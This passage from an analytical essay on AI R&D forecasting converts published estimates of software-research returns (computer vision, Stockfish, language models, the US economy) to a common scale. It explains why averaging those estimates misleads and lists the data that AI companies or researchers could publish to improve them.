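The factor of 9/16 is Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time for efficiency in image recognition divided by OpenAI's 16-month doubling time. OpenAI's figure covers progress up to 2019, but the growth in author numbers used to calculate the 1.4 runs to 2022. Multiplying by 9/16 therefore combines output growth from one period with researcher growth from another.

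The mismatch matters if the field grew unevenly. If the number of authors grew by 120% a year until 2019 and then more slowly, with the same total growth over the decade, the factor would be 0.46 instead of 0.56, and the final return would be 0.96. If early growth was 70% a year, the factor would be 0.68 and the final return 1.4.

The gap between 9 and 16 months may also be due to method or chance rather than hardware. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI's approach doesn't hold the hardware scale fixed either, since the computation needed to reach the score fell over time. Forethought thinks progress on truly fixed hardware might be slightly faster. Estimates for language models suggest a larger deduction, though. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.5-fold annual progress at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale, which implies a factor of 0.44 and would make the final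 return 0.93.

The last step turns a historical estimate into a forecast. Forethought assumes that the return falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. It expects software to advance three of those orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers the return by three tenths. The 1.2 therefore describes AI systems of about 2030. In a version of the simulation that starts from present-day AI, Forethought uses 1.7, with a range of 0.57 to 5.1.

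That version also puts the limits 14 orders of magnitude away, because it starts earlier. For the years before full automation, the main estimate uses a distance that applies only from full automation onwards. Spreading the decline over 14 orders of magnitude instead of 10 would leave a return of 1.3 in 2030.

The next table applies each of these changes separately. The last step reduces the return by 30% in every row except the bottom one.

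| Change | Final return |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.2 |
| Capability exchange rate of 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Post-training gains as large as pretraining gains | 1.6 |
| Post-training researchers included in the input (made-up staff numbers) | 1.0 |
| Experimental computing power grew as fast as labour | 0.79 |
| Labour and computing power grew as at recent language-model laboratories | 0.40 |
| Only large experiments matter, and their number never grew | 1.6 |
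| Vision authors grew by 120% a year until 2019 | 0.96 |
| Hardware-scale factor taken from language models | 0.93 |
| Limits 14 orders of magnitude from today | 1.3 |

The experiments step makes the most difference. With the same threefold allowance for error, the chance that the return exceeds one would fall from 58% to 39% if the central return were 0.79, and to 8% if it were 0.40.

### Four estimates and what they lack

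Most published figures come with less information than the computer vision return does. The table lists four of them and gives a return on the target scale only where someone has supplied a value for every conversion.

| | Stockfish | Computer vision | Language models (Greenblatt) | US economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted figure | 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.3 (withdrawn) | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Input | Tests per day | Unique authors | Adjusted labour, and computing power | Research spending divided by wages |
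| Output | Efficiency at a given playing strength | Training efficiency | Training efficiency | Total factor productivity |
| Parameter | r, fitted to a long series | r, from one growth figure and a prior | A multiple over one year | r, fitted or with λ set to one |
| Conversions available | From tests to developers, if their growth is known | Forethought's five steps | From multiple to return, to fixed chips, and to research labour | To the threshold for an economy that pays for its own research |
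| Missing information | Growth in developers; any link from chess to research ability | Growth in experimental computing power; value of a vision gain to AI research | Measurements to replace the guesses | Labour's part in the input; any link from productivity to research ability |
| Return on the target scale | None | 0.4 to 3.6, by judgement | 0.9 to 1.4, before two of Forethought's deductions | None |

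The Stockfish estimate has the best data, but it can't be put on the target scale because a stronger chess program does no research. Using Stockfish as a stand-in for AI software would require an assumption about how much research labour each doubling of efficiency provides. The return would exceed one if each doubling provided more than 1.2 doublings of research labour, or more than 2.4 with fixed chips and equal weights. Counting developers instead of tests could also change whether the return exceeds one.

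For computer vision, the result depends mainly on how fast experimental computing power grew, which is unknown. With equal weights and Forethought's other steps unchanged, the final return falls below one if that computing power grew by more than about 45% a year, roughly half the growth rate of the number of authors.

Greenblatt's figures can be converted more fully. Multiplying the labour-only returns of 0.79 to 0.99 by an exchange rate of 1.1 to 1.4, measured in speed, gives the range of 0.9 to 1.4. At 3.5-fold progress, an exchange rate of 1.1 gives returns of 0.99, and a rate of 1.4 gives 1.3. Greenblatt's more pessimistic weight for computing power would lower the 1.3 to 1.0.

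This range is narrower than Forethought's only because it leaves out most of the uncertainty in Greenblatt's guesses. It also describes historical returns. If Forethought's downward adjustments for hardware scale and worsening returns apply to language models too, the range falls to about 0.35 to 0.55. The two estimates, which both seemed to be near 1, would then differ by a factor of two or three.

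If the exponent on capital were above 0.75, the US figure would exceed the threshold for an economy that reinvests its output, but it would not exceed 1 on the target scale. It would exceed 1 only if each doubling of productivity provided three or four doublings of research labour, and the data contain no evidence on whether this happens.

### What goes wrong with an average

The average of the published figures depends on the units used. The six figures in the table at the start average about 1.6, using the middle of the range for the US economy. Writing Greenblatt's multiple of 2.3 as 1.2 doublings lowers the average to 1.4. Restating Forethought's return in terms of training efficiency changes it from 1.2 to 0.6 and lowers the average again to 1.3. Neither change reflects new evidence about software, and more changes of unit could push the average below one.

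The average also counts some evidence twice, since Forethought's 1.2 is the computer vision figure after adjustment.

Treating the spread, from about 0.25 to 4, as uncertainty about a single number is just as misleading. The 90% interval for satisfiability solvers lies entirely above one, while the US estimate is far below one, provided that research helps at all. These estimates describe different activities with different inputs, so both could be exactly right, whereas at least one would have to be badly wrong if they measured the same quantity. Even a perfect measurement of the US return would not narrow the range for AI software.

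A narrow spread among the estimates can also make people too confident. If every estimate for language models omits the same input, they can all be wrong even though they agree closely.

### Would the errors cancel out?

There is a reasonable case for comparing the figures anyway, since nobody has a clean measurement of the target return and forecasters need a starting estimate. Some differences in definition raise the figures and others lower them, so with enough estimates the errors might largely cancel. Forethought's conversion seems to support this, because its five large adjustments together changed the computer vision return by only about 14%.

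Forethought makes such a comparison in a footnote, calling Epoch AI's runtime-efficiency estimates for other fields broadly consistent with 1.2. Those estimates range from 0.83 to 3.5, and none includes an adjustment for capability or fixed chips.

Averaging estimates cancels more of their error when the errors are independent. Suppose six estimates are each typically wrong by a factor of three. If their errors are independent, their average on a logarithmic scale is typically wrong by a factor of 1.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by a factor of 2.3, and averaging a hundred such estimates would only reduce this to 2.2.

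The errors in this literature are plainly not independent:

| Shared problem | Estimates it affects | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input leaves out computing power for experiments | Those that count only authors or staff | Too high |
| Growing training runs account for part of the measured software progress | Computer vision and language models | Too high |
| Output leaves out the research value of better capabilities | Those that measure only efficiency | Too low |
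| The assumed rate of software progress is out of date | Language models | Too low |

Epoch AI and Chan et al. both raise the second problem. Epoch AI adds that existing models of an intelligence explosion leave out this effect of larger training runs.

The fourth problem, which Epoch AI also raises, is that many analyses assume the training computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Epoch AI's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and it suggests that this correction would raise estimated returns several-fold. A tenfold gain contains 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold gain, so the returns should slightly more than double if research input grew as before.

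Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI show how much depends on this one rate. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two thirds of the weight, and the table uses their growth rates for staff and computing power throughout.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Where it comes from | Labour-only return | Return if each doubling gives two doublings of research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 0.20 | 0.40 |
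| 2.5-fold | A 700-fold cut from 2019 to 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2, from Cunningham and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 3-fold | Ho and Whitfill | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 1.1 | 2.3 |

In the last column, the return exceeds one when efficiency improves by more than about 5.6-fold a year. Greenblatt's and Tadepalli's estimates depend on the same kind of rate, so an error in that rate would move all three estimates in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove the error.

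Epoch AI has little confidence in its own estimate that efficiency grows tenfold per year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold gain between two models whose algorithms are fairly similar. Better data and the effects of scale might account for the gain, but Epoch AI isn't sure they do.

Rough comparison works better between estimates that share a method. Erdil and colleagues measure runtime efficiency against a count of authors in two fields, and the growth-rate ratios are 4.17 for satisfiability solvers and 1.51 for linear programming. If both estimates omit the same inputs to the same degree, dividing one ratio by the other cancels the error. The comparison is then decent evidence that satisfiability solvers responded more to research than linear programming did, but it does not show whether either is above or below one on the target scale.

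### What an estimate must state, and who could supply it

A reader can convert an estimate to a common scale only if its authors report enough about it. In 2026, several groups proposed that AI companies publish some of the missing numbers, or that researchers run experiments to find them.

| An estimate should state | So that a reader can | Proposal that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in input and output over the same dates | Calculate a growth-rate ratio | Cunningham and colleagues: publish the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories |
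| Labour and experimental computing power separately, with their weights | Hold computing power fixed | Cunningham and colleagues: publish the share of research spending on people, data, experiments and running AI for research |
| How much of the research AI did | Correct a count of staff | Cunningham and colleagues: publish direct measures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced |
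| The kind of efficiency and the size of the training runs | Separate new ideas from gains due to scale | Epoch AI: test individual innovations at larger scales |
| Whether data and post-training count, in both input and output | Compare like with like | Epoch AI: measure software progress in post-training |
| λ and β together, with the equation they belong to | Calculate r and the speed of any acceleration | None needed, since authors already have these values |
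| Research labour gained per doubling of efficiency, in copies or in speed | Apply the threshold of one | *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, in part |

An estimate should also state the range of growth rates it covers. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion could involve rates many times higher.

Some of these numbers are more useful to know than others. Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range, and 49% of them produced an explosion. The share was 85% among the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and zero among the fifth with the slowest. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other quantities together would remove 24%. This ranking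 depends on the model, which leaves out computing power for experiments. In a model that included it, the weight of those experiments could matter as much as the rate of efficiency progress.

Companies may not want to publish their staff numbers, computing budgets and efficiency gains. Greenblatt has suggested that they could give these figures to an outside group, which would publish only the resulting return. That would protect commercial secrets, but readers could not convert the result to another definition unless the group also published the parts of the calculation.

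Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these conversions by estimating how much improvements in AI raise the productivity of AI research. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of that threshold, and is rising. This estimate covers research that people and AI do together, so it does not measure the target return after full automation.

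The exchange rate between efficiency and research labour is still the most speculative part of any conversion. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that developers regularly report how well AI performs on research tasks, such as running machine-learning experiments and replicating published work, with human results for comparison. It rates this as highly feasible because companies already publish many benchmark results.

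Researchers could adapt such tests to measure the exchange rate. They would train two models by the same method, one with twice the computation, and give both the same research problems. They would then add copies of the weaker model until its results matched those of the stronger one in the same time. If that took four copies for each copy of the stronger model, the extra training would be worth two doublings of labour. The test would have to use problems that take weeks and have no known answer, because extra copies may help much more on short benchmark tasks than in real research.
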